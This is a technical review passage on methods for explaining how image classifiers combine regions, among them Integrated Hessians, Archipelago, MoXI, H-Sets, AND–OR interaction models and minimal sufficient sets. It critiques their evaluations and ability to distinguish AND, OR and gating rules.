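Integrated Hessians, like Integrated Gradients, uses an integral because derivatives at the input alone can miss effects where the output is flat. Janizek and colleagues applied both methods to a network that computes XOR, using an input with both features on. Integrated Gradients attributed zero to both features. Integrated Hessians gave each feature a main effect of 5.48 and an interaction of −5.48 with the other, which cancel out. The output was flat at this input, so the Hessian there would have missed the interaction.

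Many image networks need an adjustment first because they use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A network built from such straight-line pieces has second derivatives of zero almost everywhere, so Janizek and colleagues replace ReLU with a smooth approximation after training. The larger obstacle is that the method computes every pair of features rather than searching among them. Their speed tests went up to 500 features, while a 224 × 224 image has 50,176 pixels and about 1.26 billion pairs, even ignoring colour channels.

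Archipelago, Tsang and colleagues' method, cuts the picture into superpixels (small regions of similar colour) and tests each pair in two contexts. It computes the four-output difference once with the rest of the picture visible and once with the rest hidden, squares both results and averages them. With only two contexts per pair, the number of masked images grows with the square of the number of regions. The method then takes the highest-scoring pairs and merges those that share a region, so A–B and B–C become one group of three.

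Archipelago merges interacting pairs that share a region because, if three regions interact as a trio, every pair among them interacts too. But it can also group regions that have no three-way effect. If the output is 1 for having A and B plus 1 for having B and C, Archipelago puts all three in one group, even though A and C don't interact. Squaring also removes the sign of each interaction, so AND and OR both get a strength of 1. The "at least two" and "at least three" four-patch classifiers both get a strength of one half for every pair, so Archipelago would correctly group all four patches but wouldn't distinguish the two rules.

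It then scores each group separately as the output with only that group visible minus the output on the baseline. Janizek and colleagues stress that this score measures the group's total effect, not the size of the interaction within it. Two regions whose effects add up without interacting can still have a large total effect.

Tsang and colleagues tested the pair search on artificial functions of 40 features. Archipelago ranked the interacting pairs perfectly for every function, while the Shapley indices ranked them at about chance level for the three functions with large AND-like terms. However, the researchers had designed the functions around the contexts that Archipelago checks. On photographs, they compared the scores of image segments with human labels showing whether each segment belonged to the predicted object. Archipelago scored 0.919 and Integrated Gradients scored 0.786, where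 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This test rewards methods for highlighting the object, so a faithful explanation of a classifier that relies on the background would score badly.

MoXI, the method of Sumiyasu and colleagues, builds up a single group of patches instead of listing pairs. It starts from a blank image and at each step reveals the patch $b$ that raises the classifier's confidence most. With $S$ as the set of patches already visible, that is the patch with the largest value of

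$$\big[v(b) - v(\varnothing)\big] + \big[v(S\cup b) - v(S) - v(b) + v(\varnothing)\big]$$

The left bracket is the patch's effect alone, and the right bracket is its interaction with what is already visible. A patch that repeats information has a negative interaction and ranks lower. A second version starts from the full image and hides patches. Ranking all 196 patches takes at most 19,306 masked images.

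The researchers tested MoXI on 1,000 photographs that a small vision transformer had classified correctly. The photographs came from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes of object. With only MoXI's top 4% of patches visible, about eight per photograph, the network still classified 90% of the photographs correctly. It classified 25% correctly when shown the patches with the highest Shapley values, and 2% when shown those ranked highest by Grad-CAM. In a photograph of a duck, MoXI revealed some of the sea as well as the bird, while the other methods revealed only the bird.

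These figures partly reflect the method's goal, since MoXI maximises confidence on masked images and the test measures accuracy on masked images. The step-by-step search can also be inefficient when the classifier needs two patches together (a strict AND). No single patch raises the confidence, so the first choice is arbitrary and the search may reveal many irrelevant patches before it completes the pair.

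A strategy that takes less computation is to look for interactions only around regions that already have high scores. Blücher and colleagues found some support for this strategy in a classifier of bird species. In five randomly chosen photographs, the strongest interactions were between the superpixels with the highest individual scores, sometimes across a distance, while randomly chosen superpixels mostly interacted weakly. The strategy fails for XOR, where both regions have a score of zero.

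### H-Sets

H-Sets, which Mehrotra, Bhusal and colleagues presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026, uses this strategy at the level of pixels:

1. Segment Anything, a general-purpose segmentation program, divides the picture into segments. Integrated Gradients scores every pixel, and the highest-scoring pixel inside a segment becomes the seed.
2. The method computes the mixed second derivative of the class logit for the seed and every other pixel, which is one row of the Hessian. It keeps the pixels whose value exceeds a threshold of 0.5. As in Integrated Hessians, a smooth function stands in for ReLU.
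3. These pixels join the seed's set. If there is still room, the method repeats the previous step from the pixels it has just added. The limit is 2,000 pixel values per set on ImageNet and 3,000 on CUB, a collection of bird photographs.
4. The method sets aside the segments that contain the seed and picks a new seed elsewhere, until it has five sets.
5. It scores each set and combines the scores into one map.

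Mehrotra and colleagues describe the segments as encouraging the method to merge pixels from the same region. In their supplement's pseudocode, however, the segments only affect which seeds are chosen, and no step checks whether an added pixel lies in the seed's segment.

The score of a set $\mathcal{I}$ comes from random subsets $T$ of its pixels:

$$a(\mathcal{I}) \approx \sum_{T} \int_0^1 \big|\nabla f\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)\cdot \hat a_T\big|\, d\alpha$$

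The unit vector $\hat a_T$ points from the baseline towards the image in the pixels of $T$ only. The score therefore measures how steeply the output changes, in either direction, as those pixels change.

Mehrotra and colleagues present this formula as an estimate of the Harsanyi dividend, but it adds the contributions of smaller subsets, which the dividend subtracts. As a result, it gives the same score to the smooth two-patch rules for AND, OR, XOR and plain averaging, even though averaging has no interaction. When each non-empty subset is counted once, A and B contribute 0.5 each and the pair contributes 0.71, for a total of 1.71 under all four rules. The scores are also equal if the formula takes the mean over subsets instead of the sum.

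The conditions on the scores also make redundancy hard to represent. No score may be negative, and the score of two separate sets taken together must be at least the sum of their individual scores. Under OR, each patch alone produces an output of 1 and both together still produce 1, so a score that matched the output would violate the second condition.

The detection step takes sign into account because it keeps only values above a positive threshold. On the smooth rules, it would accept the AND pair and reject the OR pair. However, not every H-Sets group is a synergy, for two reasons. First, the method compares new pixels with the current seed and not with each other, so two pixels in a set may well be redundant. Second, it omits the factor $(x_i - x'_i)(x_j - x'_j)$ from Integrated Hessians. This factor is negative when one pixel lies above the baseline and the other below it, so a positive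 second derivative then corresponds to a negative interaction. The finished map therefore shows groups of pixels without separating synergy from redundancy.

### What the ROAD results measure

Mehrotra and colleagues evaluated H-Sets on 1,000 correctly classified images, using four convolutional networks and both collections. Their main measure was ROAD, which tests whether a map ranks the important pixels first. It removes pixels in order of their scores and fills each gap with a noisy estimate from the surrounding pixels, which disturbs the network less than black patches would. The researchers summarised the resulting drop as

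$$\frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=1}^{L}\big\langle f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)})\big\rangle$$

where $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ of $L$ removal steps, $f$ is the output for the class originally predicted and the angle brackets denote an average over images. A higher value means that the output fell sooner or further.

| Collection and network | Integrated Gradients | Archipelago | MoXI | H-Sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
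| ImageNet, VGG | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| ImageNet, ResNet | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| ImageNet, DenseNet | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet, MobileNet | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| CUB, VGG | 0.61 | 0.06 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| CUB, ResNet | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| CUB, DenseNet | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| CUB, MobileNet | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.59 | 0.60 |

H-Sets has the highest value in every row. Its lead over Integrated Gradients ranges from 0.03 to 0.31 on ImageNet but is at most 0.05 on CUB. It is also slow, taking 16 to 46 seconds per image on ImageNet depending on the network, compared with 10 to 21 seconds for MoXI and a quarter of a second or less for Integrated Gradients.

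Results in the supplement weaken the claim that modelling interactions produced the lead. The supplement adds two methods that score pixels individually, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation. On ImageNet with VGG, they reached 0.43 and 0.36, both above H-Sets. DeepLIFT also scored higher than H-Sets with DenseNet, at 0.43 against 0.38. The supplement also reports a second measure, the correlation between the scores of random groups of pixels and the change in the logit when those pixels are replaced. For H-Sets, the average correlation ranged from 0.01 to 0.25, and in most cases the standard deviation was several times the average.

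Mehrotra and colleagues' experiments suggest that the high ROAD values depend more on the choice of seeds than on the Hessian threshold. On MobileNet, ROAD stayed between 0.37 and 0.41 as they varied the threshold from 0.1 to 0.8. They take this as a sign of robustness, but it could equally mean that the strength of the interactions has little influence on the result. Using random seeds instead of the pixels that Integrated Gradients ranked highest lowered ROAD from 0.65 to 0.50 for VGG on CUB and from 0.26 to 0.17 for ResNet on ImageNet. Replacing the pixels selected by the Hessian step with the seed's nearest neighbours would test that step more directly, but the researchers don't report such a test.

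ROAD measures whether the highlighted pixels matter to the output, so even a perfect result would not show how regions interact. Suppose a classifier uses only regions A and B, and the two are interchangeable. Any map that ranks their pixels above the rest of the picture will get about the same ROAD value, whether the regions are represented as partners, substitutes or unrelated. A method can therefore score well without identifying any interaction correctly.

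The supplement's test on a known shortcut has the same limit. Mehrotra and colleagues trained a classifier on DecoyMNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which a small patch, unrelated to the digit's shape, correlates with the label. They wanted to check that the segmentation program doesn't bias H-Sets towards meaningful objects. H-Sets highlights the patch in their one illustration, which is encouraging, but they give no success rate. The test also checks only whether H-Sets locates the shortcut, not how the classifier combines the patch with evidence from the digit.

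*Feature-level Interaction Explanations in Multimodal Transformers* (2026) treats the two kinds of interaction separately in networks that combine several types of input, such as images and text. It uses attribution to select candidate pairs, then measures synergy with the Shapley interaction index and uses a separate score for information that either feature could supply. However, even a reliable sign doesn't always identify the rule. A negative interaction may mean that two features can replace each other or that one switches the other off (*How do features act in an individual prediction?*). For example, "A or B" and "A and not B" both have an interaction of −1.

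## How to tell AND, OR and NOT apart

"A or B" and "A and not B" have the same interaction value because the interaction combines four outputs into one number, and different sets of outputs can give the same total. Whether the pneumothorax detector diagnoses untreated patients depends on which rule of this kind it uses.

### One interaction value, two rules

Let A be the edge of the lung and B the place where a chest drain would run. Suppose the detector accepts either sign, the X-ray shows both air and a drain, and the baseline shows neither. Either region alone is enough, so the two are redundant and the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1.

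Now suppose the detector outputs 1 only when both signs are present, and the patient is untreated, with air at the edge of the lung but no drain. The baseline is an X-ray of someone whose lung has healed but who still has a drain. If we keep only the patient's lung edge and fill in the rest from the baseline, the image contains both signs and the output is 1. If we also keep the patient's region B, it replaces the baseline's drain and the output falls to 0. In the table, 1 means a sign is present and 0 means it is absent.

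| Rule | Image (A, B) | Baseline (A, B) | v(∅) | v(A) | v(B) | v(AB) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| AND | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

In the AND case, the lung edge has no effect when the drain is missing, which is gating. The detector computes a plain AND, but its outputs match "A and not B" if A and B mean keeping the patient's own lung-edge and drain regions, respectively. Whether a rule seems to contain a NOT therefore depends partly on the baseline.

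With only two regions, the Shapley values resolve the ambiguity, since they are ½ and ½ in the OR case but ½ and −½ in the gated case. Together with the interaction and the baseline output, they determine all four outputs. With three regions, the three Shapley values, three pair interactions and baseline output give only seven numbers, which is too few to determine all eight outputs.

### Labelling how a feature acts

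*How do features act in an individual prediction?*, by Sejong Oh, offers a way to label redundancy and gating without examining every pair. It uses three effects of a feature $i$:

$$a = v(i) - v(\varnothing), \qquad b = v(N) - v(N\setminus i), \qquad c = v(N\setminus i) - v(\varnothing)$$

The standalone effect $a$ and the in-context effect $b$ are the results of the keeping and removal tests. The remaining-feature effect $c$ measures what all the other features achieve without $i$. Oh averages each effect over many baselines drawn from the training data, then applies the following rules in order:

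| Label | Condition | Example for A |
|---|---|---|
| Inactive | $a$ and $b$ are both negligible | The classifier ignores A |
| Standalone | $a$ and $b$ are about equal | Averaging |
| Reversed | $a$ and $b$ have opposite signs | XOR |
| Amplified | $b$ is larger in size than $a$ | AND, both signs present |
| Redundant | $b$ is smaller, and the other features alone make up at least half of the loss | OR |
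| Gated | $b$ is smaller, and the other features don't make up the loss | AND, partner missing |

In both X-ray cases, the lung edge has $a = 1$ and $b = 0$. The remaining-feature effect distinguishes the cases, because the drain alone gives an output of 1 under OR, while the patient's empty region B gives 0 under AND.

Oh tested the labels on random forests, boosted trees and small neural networks trained on synthetic tabular data, where the rule behind the data was known. A simple mapping from a feature's own effect and its interaction value to a label recognised almost every amplified, reversed and standalone case. It recognised no redundant or gated cases, which was inevitable because it cannot tell the two apart. Labels based on all three effects were correct for 74% of the redundant cases and 76% of the gated ones.

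Existing kinds of measurement can supply the extra information. When Oh applied the same rules to Shapley quantities, using the summed scores of all other features in place of $c$, overall accuracy was 88–91%, compared with 86–88% for the original method. The simple mapping's accuracy rose from zero to about 99% on redundant cases and about 75% on gated ones when it was given the partner feature's identity and whether that partner raised or lowered the output.

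On four real tabular datasets, 45–57% of the pairs of features with nearly equal SHAP values had different labels. In a model of medical insurance charges, for example, smoking had a large effect by itself, but other features changed that effect. They increased it by about $7,200 on average among smokers with a body-mass index of at least 30 and reduced it by about $8,800 among other smokers.

Oh did not test on images. With a single fixed baseline, the labels would take little compute for images, since ten regions require only 22 outputs: the full image, the blank one, and two masked versions per region. But the labels can be badly wrong when the output depends on many regions together. For example, every patch would count as inactive in the classifiers that require at least two or at least three of four patches, because single-patch tests find no effect. Larger regions would reduce this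 problem but make the explanation less precise.

The labels also describe the size of an effect better than its direction. In the gated X-ray case, the empty region B has no effect alone and lowers the output by 1 in context, so it is labeled "amplified", as is a region that supports the diagnosis as part of an AND. A reader needs the sign of $b$ to tell the two apart, and a separate pairwise test to find which region each interacts with.

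### Unique, redundant and synergistic effects

Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, argue that one signed number per pair is the wrong kind of description altogether. They also give each feature three numbers, but base them on how much the feature reduces the prediction error in different contexts. If $G_i(C)$ is the reduction from adding feature $i$ to a set $C$ of visible features, then

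$$U_i = \min_C G_i(C), \qquad R_i = G_i(\varnothing) - U_i, \qquad S_i = \max_C G_i(C) - G_i(\varnothing)$$

are its uniqueness, redundancy and synergy. Their proof uses three on-off inputs and a classifier that outputs 1 if an odd number of them are on. A random value replaces each masked input, so the average output remains ½ until all three inputs are visible. Shapley–Taylor and Faith-Shap, with terms for all three inputs allowed, give every pair a score of zero. The Shapley interaction index spreads the three-way effect over the pairs, giving each a score of ¼ in size. The three-number description gives each input a synergy of ½ and nothing else.

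Aghilar and colleagues say this failure applies to one kind of function and is not a universal impossibility. The failure also depends on the random replacement values. If all three inputs are on and the baseline has them all off, every pair has a dividend of −2, so the pair scores are no longer zero.

Their three numbers can also be the same for redundancy and gating. One example is the untreated patient whom the AND detector misses, for whom the correct output is 1. With squared error, the lung edge reduces the error by 1 when region B comes from the baseline, which contains a drain, and by 0 when region B comes from the patient's own image. The lung edge therefore has uniqueness 0, redundancy 1 and synergy 0, as it does under OR. The two cases differ only in the numbers for region B, whose uniqueness is −1 under gating and 0 under OR.

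On chest X-rays divided into 196 patches, the method matched Grad-CAM at placing its highest score inside the diseased region. It beat Grad-CAM on a deletion test, which removes the highest-ranked patches first and measures the area under the curve of the classifier's output (0.269 against 0.332, where lower is better). Neither test checks whether the patches labeled redundant or synergistic actually were.

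### Logical queries

*Towards Symbolic XAI* (2024), which the journal *Information Fusion* published in 2025, lets the user choose a logical statement and measures how much of the output goes with it. It decomposes the output into one term for every subset of features, then adds the terms on which the statement holds:

$$R(q) = \sum_{T \subseteq N:\; T \text{ satisfies } q} d(T)$$

The terms $d(T)$ can be the dividends, which isolate what each subset $T$ adds beyond its smaller subsets. A subset satisfies "A" if it contains A and "not B" if it lacks B, so the query "A and not B" keeps only the terms whose subsets contain A but not B.

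One of the examples in *Towards Symbolic XAI* is a classifier of facial expressions, with queries about the mouth and eyes. To see how such a query works, suppose that the logit for "happy" is 7 on the whole face, 5 with the eyes hidden, 2 with the mouth hidden and 1 with both hidden. (These numbers are invented.) With dividends as the terms, "mouth and not eyes" needs only two of these outputs:

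$$R(\text{mouth and not eyes}) = v(N\setminus \text{eyes}) - v(N\setminus\{\text{mouth, eyes}\}) = 5 - 1 = 4$$

The dividends of all subsets without the eyes add up to the logit with the eyes hidden, which is 5. Subtracting the dividends of the subsets that also lack the mouth, which add up to 1, gives 4 for the query "mouth and not eyes". In the same way, "eyes and not mouth" is 2 − 1 = 1, and "mouth and eyes" is 7 − 5 − 2 + 1 = 1. The query "mouth or eyes" is the sum of these three values, 6, which is also the drop in the logit when both features are hidden.

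The value of a short query built from dividends is the result of a masking test that leaves the rest of the picture visible. The value of "A and not B" is A's effect while B is hidden, and the value of "A and B" is the interaction of A and B. A query about two regions therefore needs at most four classifier outputs, even if the image has hundreds of regions.

A query's value measures a contribution, so a high value alone does not establish a rule. Establishing one also requires comparing the values for competing statements. For example, "A and not B" has a value of 1 in both the OR case and the gated case, and "A and B" has a value of −1 in both. A user who tried only these two queries could conclude that the OR detector follows the rule "A and not B". The query "B and not A" distinguishes the two cases because its value is 1 under OR and 0 under gating.

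In the query "mouth and not eyes", "not" means leaving out terms that involve the eyes. It does not mean that the absence of visible eyes raises the classifier's output for "happy". If the eyes suppressed the effect of the mouth, "mouth and eyes" would have a negative value.

### The AND–OR model

A query requires a guess about which statement might matter. Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026), in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, instead search for a short list of statements that reproduces the classifier's outputs on every masked version of an image. Apart from a constant for the fully masked image, their model is

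$$h(S) = \sum_{T} I_T^{\text{and}}\,\mathbb{1}[T \subseteq S] + \sum_{T} I_T^{\text{or}}\,\mathbb{1}[T \cap S \neq \varnothing]$$

where $S$ is the set of visible patches. An AND effect $I_T^{\text{and}}$ counts only if every patch in $T$ is visible, and an OR effect $I_T^{\text{or}}$ counts if at least one is. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions*, illustrate the idea with a dog. The nose, tongue and cheek form an AND term for the snout, so hiding any of them removes its effect. Two spotted regions form an OR term, so either is enough for the classifier to register a speckled coat.

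*Towards Symbolic XAI* objects that AND and OR alone cannot express every rule. This is true of ordinary logical formulas. Making more patches visible can never change a formula with only ANDs and ORs from true to false, so such a formula cannot express "A and not B". The AND–OR model avoids this limit by allowing negative effects. For example, it represents "A and not B" as an effect of +1 for A and −1 for the AND of A and B. However, NOT never appears in the list of effects, so a reader has to recognise it from the pattern of signs.

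To find the effects, Zhang and colleagues make their total size as small as possible while keeping the model close to the classifier on every masked image:

$$\min \sum_{T} |I_T^{\text{and}}| + |I_T^{\text{or}}| \quad\text{subject to}\quad |h(S) - v(S)| \le \epsilon \ \text{ for all } S$$

The tolerance $\epsilon$ is 2% of the average difference between the outputs on the full input and the fully masked input. Minimising the absolute values of the effects tends to set many of them to zero, as in the LASSO, a standard method for choosing a few variables in a regression.

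The main test on images used 1,000 photographs, one from each ImageNet class, and four convolutional networks. It divided an early layer's feature map into a 5 × 5 grid and used the ten blocks with the strongest average activity as "patches". Hiding a patch means replacing its activity with a fixed baseline, while the other fifteen blocks always stay visible. Ten patches give 1,024 masked states and about 2,048 candidate effects. The output is the log-odds of the correct class.

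Few effects were large, with an average of between 10.2 and 79.1 per input, depending on the model. The models tested also included language models and a network for 3D shapes. Using only the 100 largest effects, the AND–OR model reproduced the outputs on all masked states with an $R^2$ of 0.997, where 1 is a perfect match.

They explain the small number by two conditions on the output averaged over all masked states with the same number of visible patches. The average should rise as more patches become visible, and the gain from each additional patch should change gradually. These conditions give an upper bound on the number of large effects. A single patch, like the stove's fire, may still lower the output in some contexts, because the conditions apply only to the average. However, they rule out sharp thresholds. If a classifier outputs 1 when at least five of ten patches are visible and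 0 otherwise, its average jumps from 0 at four visible patches to 1 at five.

The same terms also recurred across images. For a network that detects eyeglasses, Zhang and colleagues divided 50 faces into nine parts, such as the nose, mouth and each eye. A dictionary of the 100 most frequent terms with large effects covered 83.0% of those found in an average face. This result is suggestive, but with nine parts only 81 terms with one or two members are possible, so the dictionary could include them all. Part of the overlap may reflect a preference for terms with few members.

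### Are the terms the network's own patterns?

Zhang and colleagues propose treating AND and OR terms as "primitive inference patterns" of the network, which is a stronger claim than saying that the terms summarise its outputs. Ren and colleagues, from the same group, acknowledge that a simple model can match a network's outputs without working in the same way. They also cite Cynthia Rudin, who warned that inaccurate explanations of a trained network could do harm in high-stakes settings, and Ghassemi and colleagues, who called reliance on such explanations in medicine a false hope.

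In reply, Ren and colleagues cite four properties of their terms, though these are not equally strong evidence. The terms match the output on every masked input, only a few are large, the same terms recur in different inputs, and a recurring term consistently supports the same class.

AND terms can match every masked output of any function, not just a network, because the dividends hold the same information as the outputs. Even a table of 1,024 random numbers has an exact description in AND terms. A good match with few terms is more informative, since random numbers would not allow it. *Learning to Understand* (2024), which comes from outside the group, adds support by reporting that short lists of AND-type terms were up to twice as faithful to the original function as Shapley values, or the related Banzhaf values, with the same number of terms.

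The $R^2$ of 0.997 measures how well the terms summarise known outputs, not how well they predict new ones. The model does compress 1,024 outputs into 100 effects, but the method chose those effects from some 2,048 candidates using the same outputs it was then scored on. A plain sum with ten weights would be a useful comparison, because a classifier whose patches barely interact could give a high $R^2$ without any AND or OR terms.

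A list can also be short in one vocabulary and long in another. According to *Adaptive Sparse Möbius Transforms for Learning Polynomials* (2026), functions made of a few ANDs can need a very large number of terms in the Fourier basis, where terms depend on whether an odd or even number of features is present. A single AND of ten patches, for example, needs 1,024 Fourier terms. Conversely, for the same ten patches, the rule "an odd number of patches is visible" needs only one Fourier term besides a constant but has 1,023 non-zero dividends. A short AND–OR list therefore shows that this vocabulary suits the classifier's outputs, but not that the network computes with ANDs and ORs internally.

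#### The split between AND and OR

Even within the chosen vocabulary, the description may not be unique. Ren and colleagues divide each masked output into a part for AND terms and a part for OR terms:

$$v_{\text{and}}(S) = \tfrac12 v(S) + \gamma_S, \qquad v_{\text{or}}(S) = \tfrac12 v(S) - \gamma_S$$

The numbers $\gamma_S$ are free, since they cancel when the two parts are added. The search for the smallest total effect has to settle them. With two patches, one can work out by hand whether it does:

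| Rule | Description with the smallest total effect | Total |
|---|---|---|
| AND | AND(A, B) | 1 |
| OR | OR(A, B) | 1 |
| XOR | OR(A, B) − AND(A, B) | 2 |
| Average | ½A + ½B, or ½AND(A, B) + ½OR(A, B) | 1 |
| A and not B | A − AND(A, B), or OR(A, B) − B | 2 |

The method identifies AND, OR and XOR correctly, including the AND and OR rules that share an attribution map. For averaging, however, it does not favor A/2 + B/2, which has two separate effects, over AND(A, B)/2 + OR(A, B)/2, which has two interactions. The two descriptions have the same total and number of terms, and their outputs are the same because AND(A, B) + OR(A, B) always equals A + B. The method could therefore list two interactions for a classifier that has none. The four-output difference avoids this problem because it is zero for averaging however the rule is written.

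Whether a term counts as AND or OR also depends on which state of a patch one calls present. Ren and colleagues note that an OR becomes a kind of AND if one swaps the original patches with their masked versions. "At least one patch is visible" is false only if all patches are masked, so it equals 1 minus the AND of the masked states. This matters because the baseline is a choice. In the X-ray example, changing the baseline was enough to make a plain AND look like "A and not B".

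#### Patches, masks and noise

The choice of patches affects the terms in a similar way. If a classifier needs the whole of a dog's snout, a patch that covers the snout has a single effect, but cutting the patch in two turns that effect into an AND between the halves. Zhang and colleagues can also miss interactions that involve the blocks they never hide. If a selected block and an unselected one can replace each other, hiding the selected block changes nothing, so it seems irrelevant. If the classifier needs both blocks, the selected one appears to have an effect of its own, because its partner is always visible.

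Masking also causes small disturbances in the outputs, which can add up. The AND effect of a set of ten patches adds and subtracts 1,024 outputs, so if each has an independent error of the same size, the error in the effect is about 32 times larger. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Symbolic Concepts* (2023) reports that slight noise can change the extracted interactions considerably, especially the larger ones, and describes removing it before counting the important terms. *Randomness of Low-Layer Parameters Determines Confusing Samples in Terms of Interaction Representations* (2025) describes the same step. In the 2026 model, the 2% tolerance limits how far the fit may depart from the actual outputs. This is a reasonable safeguard against noise, but the short list then partly reflects a decision about which variations to ignore.

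#### Evidence from other networks

If the terms are real patterns in the data, networks trained separately should find many of the same ones. Zhang's group recognised early that weak generalisation across networks was an obstacle to treating interactions as the patterns a network uses. *Defining and Extracting Generalizable Interaction Primitives from DNNs* (Chen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) describes this obstacle and presents a method for extracting interactions that different networks share.

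Zhang and colleagues later tested this by splitting the training images of Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, into two halves and training the same kind of network on each. They counted a term as general if it was large in both networks. More than 70% of the total effect of single-patch terms was general, compared with about a third for six-patch terms. Across terms of all sizes, 42.7% of the total positive effect and 31.6% of the total negative effect was general. The low share for negative effects matters for finding NOT rules because the model needs a negative effect to represent "A and not B".

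They interpret the unshared terms as overfitting, meaning patterns that fit one network's training images but not new ones. Their training records support this, since large terms weakened at first and then grew again as the network began to overfit. On this view, a term can correctly describe one network without recurring in another. But much of the agreement between networks comes from terms for single patches, which contain no logical rule. The evidence is therefore weakest for the complex combinations that would make the list more informative than an ordinary attribution map.

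In their discussion, Zhang and colleagues are more cautious than their term "primitive inference patterns" suggests. They write that AND–OR interactions are not the only possible representation, that a network may encode other kinds of patterns, and that their explanation is "not fully equivalent to the true function". They describe it as a projection of the network's behaviour onto a space of interactions. The experiments support that description well for the ten chosen blocks and the chosen mask. Testing whether a particular AND or OR also holds when a real object part is missing from a photograph requires editing the image.

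## Which sets of regions are enough for a prediction

A doctor who relies on the pneumothorax detector would benefit from knowing whether it can make a diagnosis from the edge of the lung without the chest drain. The doctor doesn't need the full list of the detector's AND and OR terms for this. Several methods search directly for sets of regions that preserve the prediction when a baseline replaces the rest of the image.

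### Sufficient and necessary sets

Let $v$ be the probability of the class that the network predicts for the full image. A set of regions $S$ is sufficient if

$$v(S) \ge 0.9\, v(N)$$

and minimal if none of its subsets is also sufficient. The 90% is a convention, and some researchers only require that the top label stay the same. A set is necessary if hiding it, with everything else visible, brings the probability below the threshold. Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, call the smallest sets of the two kinds the smallest sufficient region and the smallest destroying region.

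| Rule | Minimal sufficient sets | Minimal necessary sets |
|---|---|---|
| OR | A; B | A with B |
| AND | A with B | A; B |
| Average | A with B | A; B |
| At least two of four patches | All six pairs | All four trios |
| At least three of four patches | All four trios | All six pairs |

Under OR, one image has two minimal sufficient sets. An attribution map merges them into one picture, but the list of sets keeps them separate, so it distinguishes OR from AND. It also distinguishes the two four-patch classifiers. It doesn't distinguish AND from averaging, because a single patch under averaging keeps only half of the output, which is below the threshold. If the threshold were 50%, a single patch would be sufficient under averaging but not under AND.

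Dabkowski and Gal found that, in a photograph of seals, a small region with parts of one seal's face and whiskers was enough to give the classifier more than 90% confidence. The region that had to be removed to destroy the prediction was much larger and contained the evidence for all the seals. An OR rule predicts this difference because any one alternative is enough to keep the prediction, and destroying it therefore requires removing all of them.

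If revealing more patches never lowers the output, the complete list of minimal sufficient sets determines the on-off rule exactly. The rule is then an OR of ANDs, with one AND for each set. However, the list can be very long. *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and Kroening, 2023) proves that an image with $n$ pixels can have up to $\binom{n}{\lfloor n/2 \rfloor}$ minimal sufficient sets. For 49 patches, this limit is about 63 trillion. A classifier that checks whether at least half the pixels are green reaches the limit on an all-green image.

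### Structured Attention Graphs

Practical methods therefore look for a sample of the sets. Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, used beam search, which extends several partial solutions in parallel and drops the weakest at each step:

1. A 7 × 7 grid divides the image into 49 patches. An ordinary attribution map, averaged over each patch, ranks them.
2. The search starts with $w$ sets, each containing one of the $w$ highest-ranked patches. The number $w$ is the beam width, for example 3 or 15.
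3. It extends every set in 15 ways, by adding each of the 15 highest-ranked patches that the set still lacks.
4. The classifier scores all $15w$ candidates with the other patches masked, and the search keeps the $w$ candidates with the highest probability.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the sets reach 90% of the original probability. A set counts only if none of its subsets reaches that level.
6. From the sets found, the method picks three that share as few patches as possible.
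7. It then deletes patches from these three sets one at a time and records the probability after each deletion. It stops following a branch when the probability falls below 40%.

The result is a Structured Attention Graph, with the minimal sufficient sets at the top and their subsets below. A large drop between two levels shows that the deleted patch mattered in that combination. The search takes its candidates from the heatmap, so it can miss a set whose patches all have low attribution scores. Like MoXI, it has almost nothing to guide its early steps if the classifier needs several patches together.

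Shitole and colleagues ran the search on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images with a VGG network. For 80% of the images, ten patches or fewer, about a fifth of the picture, were sufficient. When patches were taken in the order given by Grad-CAM, ten or fewer were sufficient for only about half of the images. They report an average of about two sufficient sets per image if the sets share no patches, and between four and five if two sets may share one patch. These averages are hard to reconcile with a second table in the paper, which lists 79% of images as having exactly one set when no overlap is allowed. It is therefore less certain than the paper's title suggests how often an image has more than one distinct sufficient set.

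The graphs helped people predict the classifier's scores. Sixty students each saw ten pairs of partly hidden pictures and predicted which picture in each pair would score higher for the original class. Those with a Structured Attention Graph got 8.6 right on average but took longer than those with a Grad-CAM map, who got 5.3 right, close to the 5 expected from guessing. The test favors the graphs because a graph already contains the classifier's scores on other partly hidden versions of the same picture. But it does test whether people can predict what happens when particular combinations of regions are hidden, which a heatmap doesn't show.

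### How much confidence to require

Chockler and colleagues object that when the original class has a low probability, a set can keep 90% of it while another class scores higher. Their tool, MultEX, accepts a set only if the classifier's top label for it is still the original one. It masks large random blocks of the picture, subdivides the blocks that matter and repeats this from different starting blocks to rank the pixels. It then moves a circular window over the ranking until the pixels inside produce the original label, and removes any that the label doesn't depend on.

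Chockler and colleagues' figures suggest that the objection matters little at the usual threshold of 90%. At that threshold, 94% of the sets that Shitole and colleagues' search found on ImageNet kept the original top label. The share fell to 2% only when Chockler and colleagues lowered the threshold almost to zero.

The opposite choice also has a problem, because a network can give the same label with very little confidence. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, show an image that ResNet50 classified as a washbasin with a confidence of 0.6. The sufficient set they found was tiny, and the network's confidence on it was 0.04.

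The choice of criterion also changes how OR-like a classifier looks. For a ResNet50 on 3,923 ImageNet images, MultEX found at least two non-overlapping sets in 48% of the images when each set had to keep 90% of the original confidence, and in 92% when each had to keep only the label. Many of the additional sets therefore produce the same label with less confidence than the whole image does.

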